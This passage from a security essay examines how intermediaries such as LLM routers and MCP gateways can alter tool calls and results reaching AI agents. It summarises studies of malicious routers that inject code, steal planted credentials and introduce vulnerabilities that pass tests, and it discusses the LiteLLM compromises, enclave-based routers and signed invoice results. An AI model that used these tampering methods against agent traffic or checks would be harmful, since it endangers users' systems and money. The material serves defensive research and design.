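The argument also depends on where the ends are. Saltzer and colleagues contrast a live phone call with a recorded voice message. A listener on a call can ask the speaker to repeat a sentence, but the recipient of a recording cannot, so the recording has to be accurate when the system stores it. An agent that fetches an exchange rate and uses it at once is like the listener, because it can ask the bank again. The payments agent is like the recipient of the recording. It reads the invoice from a queue and has no connection to the supplier, so it cannot ask whether the account number is right.

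Some systems work well without any check between the ends. *The End-to-End Argument and Application Design* (Clark and Blumenthal, 2011) examines the role of trust in such designs. Ordinary email passes through several servers, any of which might lose or damage a message, and its designers made each server very reliable instead of having the two ends confirm delivery. Content delivery networks similarly depend on their reputation. When servers are unreliable, people add their own checks. Clark and Blumenthal describe a volunteer in Africa whose mail server kept losing messages, so she and her correspondents put sequence numbers in the subject lines and acknowledged each number by return email.

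They also separate reliability from trust, since a component can work perfectly and still serve someone whose interests conflict with the user's. On the invoice path, the company that would lose the money runs the gateway and the queue, so it has good reason to run them honestly. It has less influence over another business's model router or the supplier's hosting company. A company may reasonably rely on all of them, but it then depends on every operator staying honest and every component staying uncompromised.

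### Lost identity at Snap

Snap's engineers met the same problem with requests, which reached the receiving service under the tool server's service account instead of the identity of the engineer who had made the call. In a second test, an agent on a remote machine opened a pull request, a proposed change to a codebase, on behalf of an engineer, but GitHub attributed it to the agent's own app. According to Snap, an agent adds one more hop, and at first the company had no trusted way to carry the person's identity across it, so everyone who used a given agent appeared as that agent.

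Snap's token depends on a check at the start of the path. Only a few trusted services can obtain a token that names someone else as the requester, and each must first establish who that is. If a request begins in Slack, the service verifies Slack's signature on the message and looks up the sender before it gets the token. The gateway reads the token and forwards it with the call, and the tool server passes it on to the internal service. In Snap's diagram of this flow, the result returns to the agent without an equivalent token.

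The receiving service checks who is calling and refused the request, so Snap quickly found that the caller's identity had been lost. Few agents similarly check where a result came from. When the supplier's identity is lost at the gateway, the accounts agent gets a well-formed invoice and no error message.

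## What intermediaries have been found to change

The compromised gateway in the invoice example is hypothetical, but researchers have found real routers on the model path that altered the tool calls in a model's replies. Anyone estimating how often gateways alter tool results has to extrapolate from that evidence.

### A test of 428 routers

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid routers and 400 free ones. They bought the paid ones through Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify shops, and collected the free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones put malicious code into the tool calls they returned. Seventeen routers touched Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted, and one drained cryptocurrency from a wallet whose private key they had planted.

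The procedure was the same for every router, according to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a detailed account of the full paper:

1. The researchers registered an account with the router and obtained credentials.
2. They connected a coding agent to it from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and gave the agent a random selection of tasks that call for shell commands, package installations and file changes.
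3. The sandbox ran every tool call that came back and watched for suspicious network connections, file changes and processes.
4. A separate analysis agent reviewed the flagged runs and classified each as harmless rewriting, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

The researchers counted a router as injecting code only if it turned a tool call into an attacker-controlled command or software package. They counted a planted credential as touched only if somebody later used it on Amazon's cloud, so a router that copied a credential but never used it would not appear in the results.

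The study does not show what share of all routers alter replies. Two open-source templates account for most of the free routers, and most of the sample came from Chinese-language markets and communities. The researchers did not test enterprise or invitation-only services. The paid sample is also too small to give a reliable rate. One of the 28 paid routers altered replies, and even if the 28 were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1% to 18%.

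The sample may also contain more than nine routers that inject code, because the researchers could only send requests and examine the replies. Two of the free routers altered replies only in some sessions, and one of these targeted sessions in which the agent ran commands without asking the user. The researchers conclude that no test of fixed length can guarantee that a router is safe.

### Routers behind routers

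A customer's settings name only the first router, which may buy its access from another router. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* repeats the paper's example of a reseller that gets its access from an aggregator, which sends requests through OpenRouter to the model's host. Each service in this chain can read the plain text. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* points out that if one router in such a chain changes a tool call, the others cannot detect it.

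Liu's team also set up weakly protected relays on 20 domains and 20 IP addresses to see who would use them. Strangers added these decoys to working routes. The traffic that passed through them totaled about two billion tokens, the units in which models process text, and included 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex from 398 projects or machines. A relay operator could have changed the commands in all 440 sessions, and in 401 of them the agent was already running commands without approval.

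The people running those sessions had no way to know that their traffic passed through the researchers' machines. A reviewer who tries to list every hop on the model path has the same problem, because the list beyond the first router depends on what each operator discloses.

### What one changed field can do

Luo and colleagues studied what happens after a router alters a reply. They ran their own copy of new-api, a popular open-source relay, in front of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They made the relay change the part of each reply that the agent executes.

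The main experiment used bug fixes for Django, a framework for building websites. The developer could see public tests that checked whether the fix worked, while a hidden check looked for a security weakness. The relay changed an edit in the model's patch to introduce such a weakness. Twelve of the 18 bugs allowed this change, which gave about 60 runs across the five models. The code failed the hidden check in 69.0% of the altered runs (95% confidence interval 57.6% to 77.4%) and in 10.5% of the unaltered runs, where the model itself had written the insecure code.

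The altered patches passed the public tests in 51.7% of runs. For honest patches, the paper reports 58.1% in its table and 61.0% in its text. The 69.0% of altered runs that failed the hidden check therefore include some that also failed the public tests, and those failures might have alerted a developer. Together, the 51.7% and 69.0% figures imply that between 21% and 52% of altered runs passed the public tests but failed the hidden check.

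The effect was clearer on APPS, a collection of programming problems. Each model received 100 of them. Of the altered solutions that passed the public tests, 99.7% carried the altered behaviour, and no honest solution did. Altered solutions passed those tests 62.4% of the time, compared with 65.4% for honest ones, so a developer would have had little warning from the test results.

In a case study with Claude Code, the relay changed one line of a Django fix so that the site displayed untrusted text without first making it safe, which could let an attacker run code in a visitor's browser. All the unit tests passed, and with each of the five models, the agent reported that the fix was verified.

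Luo and colleagues also used AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks. The changed tool calls achieved the attacker's aim in 72.5% of cases overall, and in 81.2% of banking cases with Claude Opus 4.6. Of these experiments, the banking tasks are closest to invoice 4471.

The main percentages come from single runs, and the hidden check is only a proxy for real-world security. The relay was built to alter replies, so the results show what a dishonest router could do, not how common such routers are.

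Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, tested whether coding agents would block altered tool calls without human approval. They wrote 400 malicious calls and inserted each one into recordings of three programming tasks, for 1,200 runs per configuration. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of them, even in the more restrictive modes tested. The study left out modes in which a person approves each step, so it doesn't show how many calls an attentive user would have caught.

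Some of those modes include an automated review of each tool call, but the review requests went through the same router, which could therefore tamper with the review too. The tool path would have the same problem if the accounts agent asked the gateway to confirm an account number that the gateway had changed.

### How well content checks work

All three research groups also tested checks that a customer can add without help from the model's provider. The figures for Liu's team come from *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*.

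| Check | Altered tool calls caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gate, Liu and colleagues | 100% of ordinary samples, 0% once the attacker had prepared for the gate | 1.0% of harmless commands |
| Anomaly screening, Liu and colleagues | 89.0% of changed commands, 50.0% of changed packages | 6.7% of harmless calls |
| Allowlist, Fu and colleagues | 31% to 44% | 30% to 44% of blocked calls were harmless |
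| Review by a second model, Fu and colleagues | 39% to 64% | 9% to 53% of blocked calls were harmless |
| Perplexity filter, Luo and colleagues | 30% on APPS, 9% on Django | Limit set at 5% |

The policy gate blocks shell commands that download from unlisted domains or install unlisted packages. It is essentially an allowlist, yet it caught every ordinary sample while Fu's caught fewer than half. The samples explain much of the difference. Liu's team tested the gate on 1,000 altered commands, all of the two kinds it checks for. Of Fu's 400 malicious calls, 123 created or edited files, and some introduced bugs, so they often contained no domain or package to look up. The gate's 100% detection rate therefore applies to a narrow class of changes and to attackers who don't expect a gate.

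Anomaly screening scores each tool call on features such as risky shell patterns. At a false alarm rate of 6.7%, an agent that makes 1,000 harmless calls a day would trigger 67 false alerts, and staff might soon ignore them. With the rate limited to 1%, the screen caught 43.5% of changed commands and almost no changed packages.

The second model did somewhat better than the allowlist in most of Fu's tests. Its requests went directly to its provider, so the router could not tamper with them.

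The best content detector that Luo and colleagues tried on code was a perplexity filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. A classifier trained to detect prompt injection (text meant to give a model unauthorised instructions) caught 2% on APPS and 9% on Django. A set of policy rules caught nothing, because the altered code was valid and plausible.

Liu's third defence was an append-only log, meaning that the software can add entries but cannot change old ones. It records each request and reply, the router's address and a hash of the reply, and each entry takes up about 1.26 kilobytes. The log does not stop a bad router, but an investigator can use it to identify which sessions went through one. It contains the reply that the client received, so the investigator still needs a copy from the provider to find out whether the reply was changed.

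An allowlist might work better for payments than for code, because a supplier has only a few bank accounts. The company's staff could confirm each account number with the supplier by phone, and the payments agent could refuse to pay any other account. That would stop the false account number in the gateway example, but not a changed amount.

### Why content cannot establish origin

Suppose the accounts agent receives an invoice with an account number it has never seen. The supplier may have changed banks, or the gateway may have replaced the old number. The agent could receive exactly the same bytes in both cases, so a detector that has only those bytes must give the same answer in both. It will either reject a genuine invoice or accept a false one. A more capable detector has the same problem, because the cases differ in what happened to the message before it arrived.

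The account number's built-in check digits don't help either. They catch typing errors, but anyone can compute correct ones for a different account.

The same problem occurs in code. In 10.5% of the honest Django runs, models wrote patches that failed the security check, so an insecure line may well have come from the model. A router could also replace a good line with a different good line, and a detector for harmful code would not flag the change.

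A large set of replies can give some statistical evidence of their origin. Luo and colleagues tested whether sets of replies followed the same distribution as the model's own, using a threshold that should wrongly flag 5% of honest sets. The test flagged 54.2% of the altered runs. Such a test may give grounds to suspect a router, but the payments agent can't use it to decide whether to pay a single invoice.

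Luo's and Liu's teams both propose instead that the provider sign the part of the reply that the agent executes. As of April 2026, Liu's team knew of no major provider that did this for tool calls and no such mechanism in MCP.

### The LiteLLM compromises

An honest operator can also end up running a malicious intermediary. LiteLLM is an open-source router that companies can host themselves. Fu and colleagues report more than 240 million downloads of its container image, a ready-to-run package of the software. Attackers inserted malicious code into its releases twice in 2026.

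In the first incident, on March 24, somebody uploaded LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, where they stayed available for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The code collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a domain that LiteLLM did not own. Customers who ran the official container image were safe because it pinned its components to specific versions. The next day, Schaumann's *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (2026) warned a public security mailing list that the release also installed a backdoor.

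Accounts of the cause differ. Help Net Security and Liu's paper attribute the incident to dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches an attacker's package instead of the intended one. LiteLLM traces it to the earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner used in its release process. LiteLLM's explanation deserves more weight because the company investigated its own systems.

The March incident shows that an attacker can take over a router's position on the path, but it is not evidence that this attacker changed any messages. Liu's team treats it as an example of altered tool calls at scale because code inside the router could have changed any reply, but LiteLLM's report describes stolen credentials and mentions no altered replies.

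After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process and began signing its container images. On October 21, according to LiteLLM (2026), its own release pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version 1.107.0. This version also stole credentials, and it loaded tools for running code remotely. It reached the container registries as well as PyPI, so choosing the container image no longer protected customers. Customers who checked the signature would presumably have found it valid, because the pipeline had signed the release.

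Routers also change messages by mistake. In July 2026, two LiteLLM versions altered some Claude Code requests before passing them to Amazon's model service, moving the system instructions to a different field. The replies were still correct, but the change stopped the service from reusing stored work from earlier requests, and affected customers' daily spending rose two- to threefold. The problem lasted six days, and customers could notice it only from their bills and from how often the service reused stored work. A customer would have little chance of noticing a similar deliberate change from the replies alone.

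### What carries over to tool results

An MCP gateway has the same kind of access as a router, and the agent has no signature from the origin to check. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, Liu's paper states that a malicious MCP server could return forged results by similar means. Luo and colleagues extend their argument to enterprise gateways and expect the problem to grow as more systems adopt MCP. Both groups base these claims on the architecture, since they measured only the model path.

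The rate of nine in 428 describes a market of cheap and free resellers, some of which may exist to exploit their customers. It does not carry over to companies, which usually run their own gateway or buy one under contract. The LiteLLM compromises are a better guide for them, because the affected companies had chosen the software and ran it themselves. LiteLLM can also proxy MCP traffic, so a malicious release could end up on the tool path too.

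An agent executes an altered tool call directly, but an altered tool result usually goes to the model first, and the model may not act on it. On the Agent Security Bench, a set of simulated agent tasks, malicious instructions placed in what the agent observed, such as a tool's output, succeeded 28.1% of the time. Attacks that altered tool calls succeeded 89.1% of the time. Luo and colleagues caution that the two figures are not directly comparable, since injected instructions work only if the model follows them.

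The lower figure says little about invoice 4471, because a false account number is ordinary data and gives the model nothing to refuse.

The closest experiment to altering a tool result is a variant in which Luo's relay changed the request on its way to the model, since those requests carry tool results. The changed requests redirected the agent on 98.9% of the Agent Security Bench tasks and made the hidden security check fail in 55.6% of the Django runs, but had no effect on APPS. The researchers used the variant only as a reference point and did not single out tool results.

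None of these studies measured how often MCP gateways alter results, and nobody seems to have published a count. The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that gateways don't alter results, since neither agent on the invoice path would notice a change.

A company can test its own gateway by putting a test server behind it, having the server return known invoices, and comparing what the server sent with what the agent received, including both copies of the account number. The gateway may harmlessly reformat a result, so the test should compare values as well as bytes. A clean test would rule out a fault that affects every message, but the gateway might still alter results the test did not include.

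## Deciding whether the session is enough

Whether a tool result needs more than an authenticated session depends mainly on who carries it and what people do with it afterwards. A company can therefore decide which results need more, even though nobody has published how often gateways alter them.

### Four questions to ask about a result

One agent may fetch weather forecasts and invoices through the same software, so these questions apply to one kind of result at a time:

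1. Does any party outside the company's control terminate TLS?
2. Will anyone other than the first receiver rely on the result?
3. Will anyone store the result, or dispute it later?
4. What would one false field cost?

A company can answer the first question by tracing the path. It controls a gateway if it decides who can log in, which version runs and where the logs go. With a hosted gateway, it may decide none of these, however good the contract is. A load balancer or content delivery network that the origin's operator chose counts as part of the origin here.

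The second question is easy to answer wrongly because results get passed on. An agent that writes a summary into a support ticket passes the result to everyone who reads the ticket and to any agent that later searches the tickets.

If only the company's own systems will read the stored copy of a result, the agent can add a MAC when the result arrives and check it before each use. In a dispute with the supplier, the company needs the supplier's signature on the result, because the company could have made the MAC itself.

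The fourth question is about the most expensive field, since an attacker can choose which one to change. Let L be the loss before anybody notices, C the yearly cost of signing, and p the yearly chance that somebody takes over the gateway. Signing is worth its cost if

```text
p × L > C,   or   p > C / L
```

Suppose the payments agent pays out 1 million euros a month, and suppliers take a month to complain about missing payments. An attacker could then divert up to 1 million euros. If signed invoices cost the company 20,000 euros a year, they are worth having once p exceeds 2%. Nobody knows p precisely, but the company can judge whether it is likely to be below 2%.

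If the first three answers are all no, the session is enough, provided the company protects any gateway it runs in proportion to the fourth answer, the harm a false field would do. If that harm would be negligible, the session is enough whatever the other answers are. The hard cases are those where a false field would do serious harm and at least one of the first three answers is yes.

### A forecast, a search and an invoice

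Suppose a delivery company's agent connects directly to a weather service each morning to decide whether to send out open trucks. The session is enough here because no outside party terminates TLS, only this agent uses the forecast, and it discards the forecast by noon. At worst, a false forecast means a wet load.

An insurer could call the same tool over the same kind of connection and need a signature. If a crop policy pays out when rainfall drops below a limit, the payment depends on a single reading, which the insurer will store and the farmer may dispute.

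In the second case, an employee's assistant searches internal documents through the company's own gateway. The company controls every machine that terminates TLS, the employee reads the answer, and a false result might waste an hour. A well-protected gateway is enough. A signature from the search server would add little if the same administrators run the server and the gateway, since they could change a document on either machine. The company should ask the questions again if it moves to a hosted gateway, or if an agent starts to act on facts from the search, such as a supplier's bank details.

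For invoice 4471, the session is not enough on any of these counts. The company controls its gateway, but an outside router also handles the account number if the model writes the payment instruction. The payments agent gets the number second-hand, the queue may store it overnight, and the supplier could later deny having sent it. One false number costs 1,250.00 euros, and whoever changed it could also change the number on the next invoice.

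### What each option leaves trusted

| Option | What the consumer still has to trust | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Connect directly to the origin | The origin, whoever holds its TLS key, and the certificate authorities | No central filtering or logging, and no proof for anyone else |
| Operate and harden the gateway | The gateway's software, updates and administrators, and every party after it | One compromise affects every result |
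| Run the intermediary in attested hardware | The hardware maker, the audited code and whoever approves new versions | No proof for later consumers unless the design adds receipts |
| Sign at the origin | The origin and its handling of the signing key | The origin has to cooperate, and edits can break the signature |

If the accounts agent connected directly to the supplier, the payments agent would still get the account number second-hand. The payments agent could instead take only the invoice number from the queue and fetch the invoice itself. Its own session would then show that the supplier's server sent the account number. This is probably the best remedy when a supplier refuses to sign anything. But the payments agent would need its own credentials and network access, and the company would still have no proof to show a court.

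Hardening a gateway mostly means reducing the number of people and programs that can change a result. The company can limit administrator accounts, remove plug-ins it doesn't need, and review each software update before installing it. The NSA also recommends logging cryptographic hashes of results where feasible. The tool server and the agent should each keep such a log somewhere the gateway cannot write, so that an investigator can compare the two hashes to catch a dishonest gateway. Harmless reformatting would also make the hashes differ, and the comparison can stop a payment only if somebody makes it before the money leaves.

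### A router in attested hardware

A third option is to make the intermediary prove which program it is running. It can do this by running in an enclave, an isolated region of a computer that the machine's operating system and administrators cannot read or modify. The hardware hashes the exact program image in the enclave and signs a document containing this hash, which is called a measurement. A remote client can check the signed document, called an attestation, before sending any data.

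Xie and colleagues used this technique to build AEGIS, a router for the model path that protects its customers from its own operator. Only the code that carries requests and replies runs in the enclave. Login, billing and the choice of provider account stay on the operator's ordinary machine. A connection works as follows:

1. The operator publishes the source code, the build instructions and the expected measurement, signs them, and enters them in a public append-only log.
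2. The client reviews the code, rebuilds it and checks that the result has the same measurement. It then pins that measurement, meaning that it will accept no other.
3. At the start of a session, a small program next to the agent sends the enclave a fresh random number, or nonce. The enclave returns an attestation.
4. The small program checks the hardware maker's signature, confirms that debugging is off, and compares three values.
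5. If everything matches, the program releases the agent's request. The enclave forwards the body unchanged to a destination fixed in its code and returns the reply unchanged.

The comparison in step 4 is:

```text
measurement in attestation       = pinned measurement
nonce in attestation             = nonce just sent
certificate hash in attestation  = Hash(certificate of this TLS session)
```

The third line prevents the operator from showing a genuine enclave's attestation while terminating the TLS session somewhere else.

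The router adds little delay. For short requests, it added a median of 5.7 milliseconds. The same relay code took 3.7 milliseconds as an ordinary program, so the hardware protection accounts for 2.0. Opening a session adds a one-time 12 milliseconds. The delay grows with message size, to a median of 52 milliseconds at 1 megabyte and 183 at 4 megabytes. Xie and colleagues measured these overheads using a modified enclave image and a local stand-in for the provider. In separate runs with the real image and three real providers, median response times were between 902 and 1,175 milliseconds, so a user would hardly notice the added delay.

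In the researchers' tests on a plain router, a malicious operator could rewrite tool calls, swap software packages, attack only selected sessions and steal secrets. None of these attacks worked against AEGIS.

Those guarantees depend on the audit in step 2, because an attestation identifies a program without showing that the program is trustworthy. The relay is only 851 lines long so that clients can realistically read it. Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in the code and asked two coding agents to look for them. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. The researchers regard this test as a pilot, and it provides little evidence about whether an audit would catch faults hidden by a patient attacker.

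Updates are a weak point. A client can avoid rebuilding each version by accepting any new measurement signed by a key it already trusts. If somebody used that key to sign a malicious version, the public log would record it for investigators but wouldn't stop a client from accepting it.

The design also assumes that the hardware is sound and the provider is honest. It does not cover physical attacks on the enclave, and the operator can still observe the size and timing of each message.

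AEGIS carries model traffic, and a tool gateway would be harder to protect in the same way. AEGIS is convincing because its code only copies bytes. Companies often install gateways to filter or edit results, and if attested code changes the content, the attestation proves only that this code ran. The code would also be longer. By the same counting method, AEGIS has 1,236 lines, while the nearest open-source gateway that transforms messages inside an enclave has 10,434.

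Attestation would also leave the payments agent without evidence. Like the certificate in a TLS handshake, an AEGIS attestation can be relied on only by the client in that live session. Xie and colleagues note that a deployment could add signed receipts for later checking, as the transforming gateway does. Without receipts, attested hardware protects against an untrusted intermediary but doesn't help when a message is passed on, stored or disputed.

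### Adopting protection in stages

Attestation needs the router operator's cooperation, and signing needs the provider's. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems*, a paper from the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, argues that detection alone cannot solve the trust problem that routers create, and that a defence will work only if users, routers and providers each have a reason to adopt it.

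The paper therefore combines existing mechanisms into phases, each designed to benefit its adopters immediately, even if the rest of the industry hasn't adopted it. The researchers also built a prototype compatible with LiteLLM, and report that it keeps the router useful and improves users' privacy with acceptable overhead. Their argument about incentives doesn't depend on the prototype.

The invoice company could plan its tool path in the same way. Hash logs on both sides of the gateway help its investigators from the first day and require only a copy of the log from most suppliers. Fetching high-value invoices a second time, directly from the payments agent, protects the largest payments without a new format. The company could then introduce signed invoices, beginning with the suppliers it pays the most. A supplier has a reason to agree because it goes unpaid when somebody diverts a payment.

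### What official and community guidance recommends

The NSA's May 2026 paper has the most direct recommendation. It notes that MCP relies on TLS to protect messages and does not check their integrity itself. According to the paper, developers can add signatures inside the JSON payload of sensitive messages, and messages should include an expiry time and data for detecting replays.

The paper doesn't specify a format or whose key should sign the result. A company could sign every result at its gateway and reasonably claim to have followed the advice, but the payments agent would still learn nothing about the supplier. The text on replay mostly covers binding requests to a time and context, so a team has to work out for itself how to bind a result to the request it answers.

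The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose contributors include staff from Anthropic, Google and IBM, is more cautious about signed results. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security*, which the group's governing board approved in January 2026, says developers must sign the code of their MCP servers. It says end-to-end signatures can prove the authenticity of what a server returns "when supported". A customer can use a code signature to check which program the supplier released, but the payments agent can't use it to check who wrote invoice 4471.

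The same paper lists running MCP servers and clients in attested hardware among the things organisations must do, which is a much larger job than signing an invoice. It describes a man in the middle as an attacker who exploits insecure transport, such as missing TLS or a client that fails to validate certificates. That description excludes a compromised gateway with valid certificates on both sides, which may explain why the paper says so little about result signatures.

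OWASP, a foundation that publishes software security standards, has a third document, the *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*. Version 1.0 contains 191 testable requirements, each at one of three levels. Level 1 is a baseline for every AI system, Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 is for high-assurance settings such as critical infrastructure and regulated industries.

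Signed tool results reportedly appear only at Level 3, as item 10.4.10. razashariff writes in *The NSA just published an MCP security playbook* that the item has MCP servers sign their responses with a nonce and a timestamp, so that the calling agent can verify origin, integrity and freshness. The post promotes razashariff's own signing protocol, so it is weak evidence of the standard's wording. An April 2026 blog post, *The first real standard for AI security*, also places message signing at 10.4.9 and 10.4.10, but item numbers changed while the standard was in draft. Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0* summarises the released MCP chapter for security managers and doesn't mention signed responses.

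The item's number, level and wording are therefore unconfirmed, and an auditor should check them in OWASP's published 1.0 folder before relying on them. OWASP recommends including the version in any citation, so this item would be cited as `v1.0-C10.4.10`.

If the item is at Level 3, a company could meet Level 2 without any signed results. OWASP says most production systems should aim for at least Level 2, and a payments agent fits its description of that level well. The levels describe whole systems, so they are too coarse to determine which of an agent's results need a signature.

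The research institute RAND lists signed data exchange between a model, its retriever and its tools among the measures in its security guide, under the title *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks*.

### The case against signing

Signing requires the supplier to protect a key, replace it from time to time and revoke it if somebody steals it, and every customer has to learn of each change. The invoice server needs access to the key whenever it answers a request. A thief who steals it can deceive all of the supplier's customers, whereas taking over one company's gateway only lets a thief deceive that company. If a key expires over a weekend, genuine invoices will start to fail verification, and somebody will be tempted to switch it off.

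Few companies have the systems to sign tool results. The security vendor Bastion's *OWASP MCP Security Guide* lists cryptographic tool manifests, which are signed descriptions of what a server's tools do, as a remaining implementation problem. A manifest changes only when the tools change, but results differ with every call, so the server has to sign each one while the agent waits.

Signing complete responses can also cost companies functions they bought the gateway for. Microsoft's *MCP OWASP Top 10 mapping* describes a component that strips secrets such as API keys from every tool response before the response reaches a log or a later consumer. This filtering is useful, but it would invalidate a signature over the complete response. A company that had to choose between the two might sensibly keep the filter, because leaked passwords are a more familiar problem than altered invoices.

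Some security engineers would go further and say that a well-run gateway is the right place for trust. The Center for Internet Security's *Securing the Integration Protocol* comes close to this view for requests, saying that the server or gateway, never the model, must enforce identity, token validation and access control. One can extend the argument to results, since the gateway checks the supplier's certificate, keeps the log and can block a suspicious response. The company can also patch one gateway far more easily than persuade hundreds of suppliers to sign their results.

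Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* fits this approach, specifying message signing with HMAC, a common kind of MAC, and nonces to protect against replay. Inside one company, shared keys are simpler to manage than key pairs, but they don't protect against a gateway that holds the key.

The argument for the gateway is convincing for internal search, where the company owns both ends, the stakes are low, and the filter probably does more good than a signature would. It is weaker for gateways that handle payments, because a single compromise affects every invoice. The NSA also warns that MCP-aware security proxies are at an early stage and that companies should be careful about using them with sensitive data. Even a perfect gateway couldn't settle a dispute, because its logs are the company's own records.

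The cost of keys is a good reason to sign selectively. If the payments agent pays only accounts on a confirmed list, a false amount could cause the largest remaining loss. For small, regular invoices, the company may decide that the list and a spending limit are enough, and ask for signatures only from suppliers whose invoices are large or vary widely.

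## Deciding what the signature must cover

If the supplier agrees to sign its invoices, it has to sign everything the payments agent will assume about each one, including which request it answers and which customer it is for. If the supplier signed only the invoice number, amount, currency and account number, someone at the gateway couldn't change those values unnoticed, but could still deliver yesterday's invoice as today's, or one customer's invoice to another, and the signature would verify.

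### A signed version of invoice 4471

The supplier could put all of this into one JSON object and sign it:

```json
{
  "type": "tool-result-v1",
  "server": "https://invoices.supplier.example",
  "tool": "get_invoice",
  "tool_version": "3.2.0",
  "request_digest": "sha256:<64 hexadecimal characters>",
  "nonce": "9f2c61d07be84a35c1e0d7764ab3f512",
  "issued_at": "2026-12-04T09:15:00Z",
  "expires_at": "2026-12-11T09:15:00Z",
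  "audience": "company.example",
  "is_error": false,
  "content": {
    "invoice_id": "4471",
    "amount": "1250.00",
    "currency": "EUR",
    "account": "DE89370400440532013000"
  }
}
```

MCP does not define this object, so the field names are only examples. The accounts agent chooses a fresh random nonce and sends it with the tool call, and the supplier fills in the other fields.

An attacker who cannot forge a signature may still hold genuine signed results. For each field, the table shows what the attacker could pass off as the answer if the signature did not cover that field.

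| Field | Possible substitution without it |
|---|---|
| `content` | The same invoice with another account number or amount |
| `type` | Something the supplier signed for another purpose, such as a tool description |
| `server` | A dummy invoice from the supplier's test server, if it shares the key |
| `tool` | The output of a `get_draft_invoice` tool for the same invoice number |
| `tool_version` | An answer from an old release that left out tax |
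| `request_digest` | The genuine answer to invoice 4470, presented for 4471 |
| `nonce` | An earlier answer to exactly the same request |
| `issued_at`, `expires_at` | Yesterday's invoice, given to a consumer that did not choose the nonce |
| `audience` | An invoice 4471 that the supplier issued to another customer |
| `is_error` | A refusal presented as a valid invoice |

The `type` field does the same job as the fixed text in the TLS handshake signature. *AEX* (Guan, 2026), a proposal for signing model API replies, similarly puts a different label in front of each kind of object before hashing or signing it.

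### Unsigned parts of a result

If the supplier signs only the structured copy of the account number, a gateway can change the text copy, which may be the one the model reads. Under the IETF standard for HTTP message signatures, a verifier should trust only the signed parts of a message. The agent's software should therefore take the account number from the signed object and give the model no other copy.

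A receipt can have the same gap. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the agent's own software records each tool call and computes a MAC over an identifier, the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, and the time. The receipt also contains the number of results and the call's duration, but the MAC covers neither. A consumer with the full output can recount the results, but one with only the receipt has to trust the count.

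The signed object can contain a hash of the content instead of the content itself. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), a draft protocol for signing MCP messages, does this because earlier drafts nested one JSON text inside another, and different libraries escaped the inner text differently. The verifier must then hash the content it received and compare the result with the signed hash. If it checks only the signature, somebody can replace the content and leave the hash unchanged.

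The signature should cover the error status when an error can come with usable data. Suppose the supplier has withdrawn invoice 4471 and returns the old details marked as an error. If the error flag is unsigned, changing it from `true` to `false` would make the invoice appear payable again. An HTTP signature can cover the response's status code, but that doesn't protect a tool error reported inside a successful HTTP response. The supplier should also sign its refusals, or anyone on the path can forge an "invoice not found" response.

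### Naming the server and the release

The signature already identifies a key, but it must also cover the server's name, because a company may use one key for several servers and the verifier needs a name to compare with the key's owner. Without that comparison, another supplier could pass off a false invoice by signing it with its own valid key.

A version number such as 3.2.0 is only the server's own claim. Sharif's draft includes a more precise identifier, a hash of the tool's name, description, input schema and author. This hash changes when somebody edits the description but not when somebody changes the tool's code. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026), the hash that identifies a release covers the manifest, code and dependencies, so it also changes when the code changes. A customer can check such a hash for a local server because it has the server's files. For a remote server, the hash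 is still a claim, but it is signed, and an investigator can use it to find every result from a faulty release.

### Binding the result to its request

A careful agent that requested invoice 4471 would notice if it received invoice 4470, because each invoice contains its number. Many results, however, do not identify the request they answer. A tool that checks whether a bank account belongs to a supplier might return only `true`, and a gateway could present the `true` for one account as the answer about another.

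To prevent this, the supplier hashes the request that it received:

```text
request_digest = SHA-256(canonical({
    "name": "get_invoice",
    "arguments": { "invoice_id": "4471" }
}))
```

Here `canonical` means the fixed byte form described below. The accounts agent computes the same hash from the request it sent and compares it with the one the supplier signed. If the gateway changed the number to 4470 on the way out, the supplier signs a hash for 4470 and the comparison fails. The payments agent can make the same comparison if the accounts agent sends it the tool's name and arguments along with the invoice.

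Every MCP response repeats the `id` of its request, but the `id` identifies the request less reliably than a digest would. It may be a simple counter, in which case two conversations can both have a request 17. Sharif's signature covers the whole response, including the `id`, but not a digest of the request.

The IETF standard for HTTP signatures lets a server's signature on a response also cover parts of the request, such as the method, host and path. MCP clients send every call to a single address with the same method, so these parts are identical for 4470 and 4471. The arguments are in the request body, which the response signature can cover only if the client sent a digest of the body in a header.

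An example in draft 15 of that standard tied the response to the request by signing the request's signature. *Request-Response Binding Issues in httpbis-message-signatures-15* (Jackson, 2023) showed that this does not work, because common signature schemes guarantee nothing when signers choose their keys dishonestly. With such a key, the same signature value can be valid for a different message, so an attacker could take the server's genuine response to one user and present it as the answer to another request. FAPI 2, a security specification for financial APIs, had made this kind of link mandatory, and its developers temporarily removed the section on HTTP signatures, according to *Issue with http sig request/response binding*, an entry in their issue tracker. The final IETF standard advises against the practice and recommends that the response signature cover all the request components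 that the client signed.

A digest of the whole request no longer matches if a gateway adds something harmless, such as a tracking number. Guan therefore lets the client choose one of three modes. The digest can cover the whole request, everything except named top-level fields, or only named top-level fields. The last mode also records which of the named fields were absent. Without that record, a gateway could add an optional field such as `include_drafts` to a request that lacked it, and the digest would still match.

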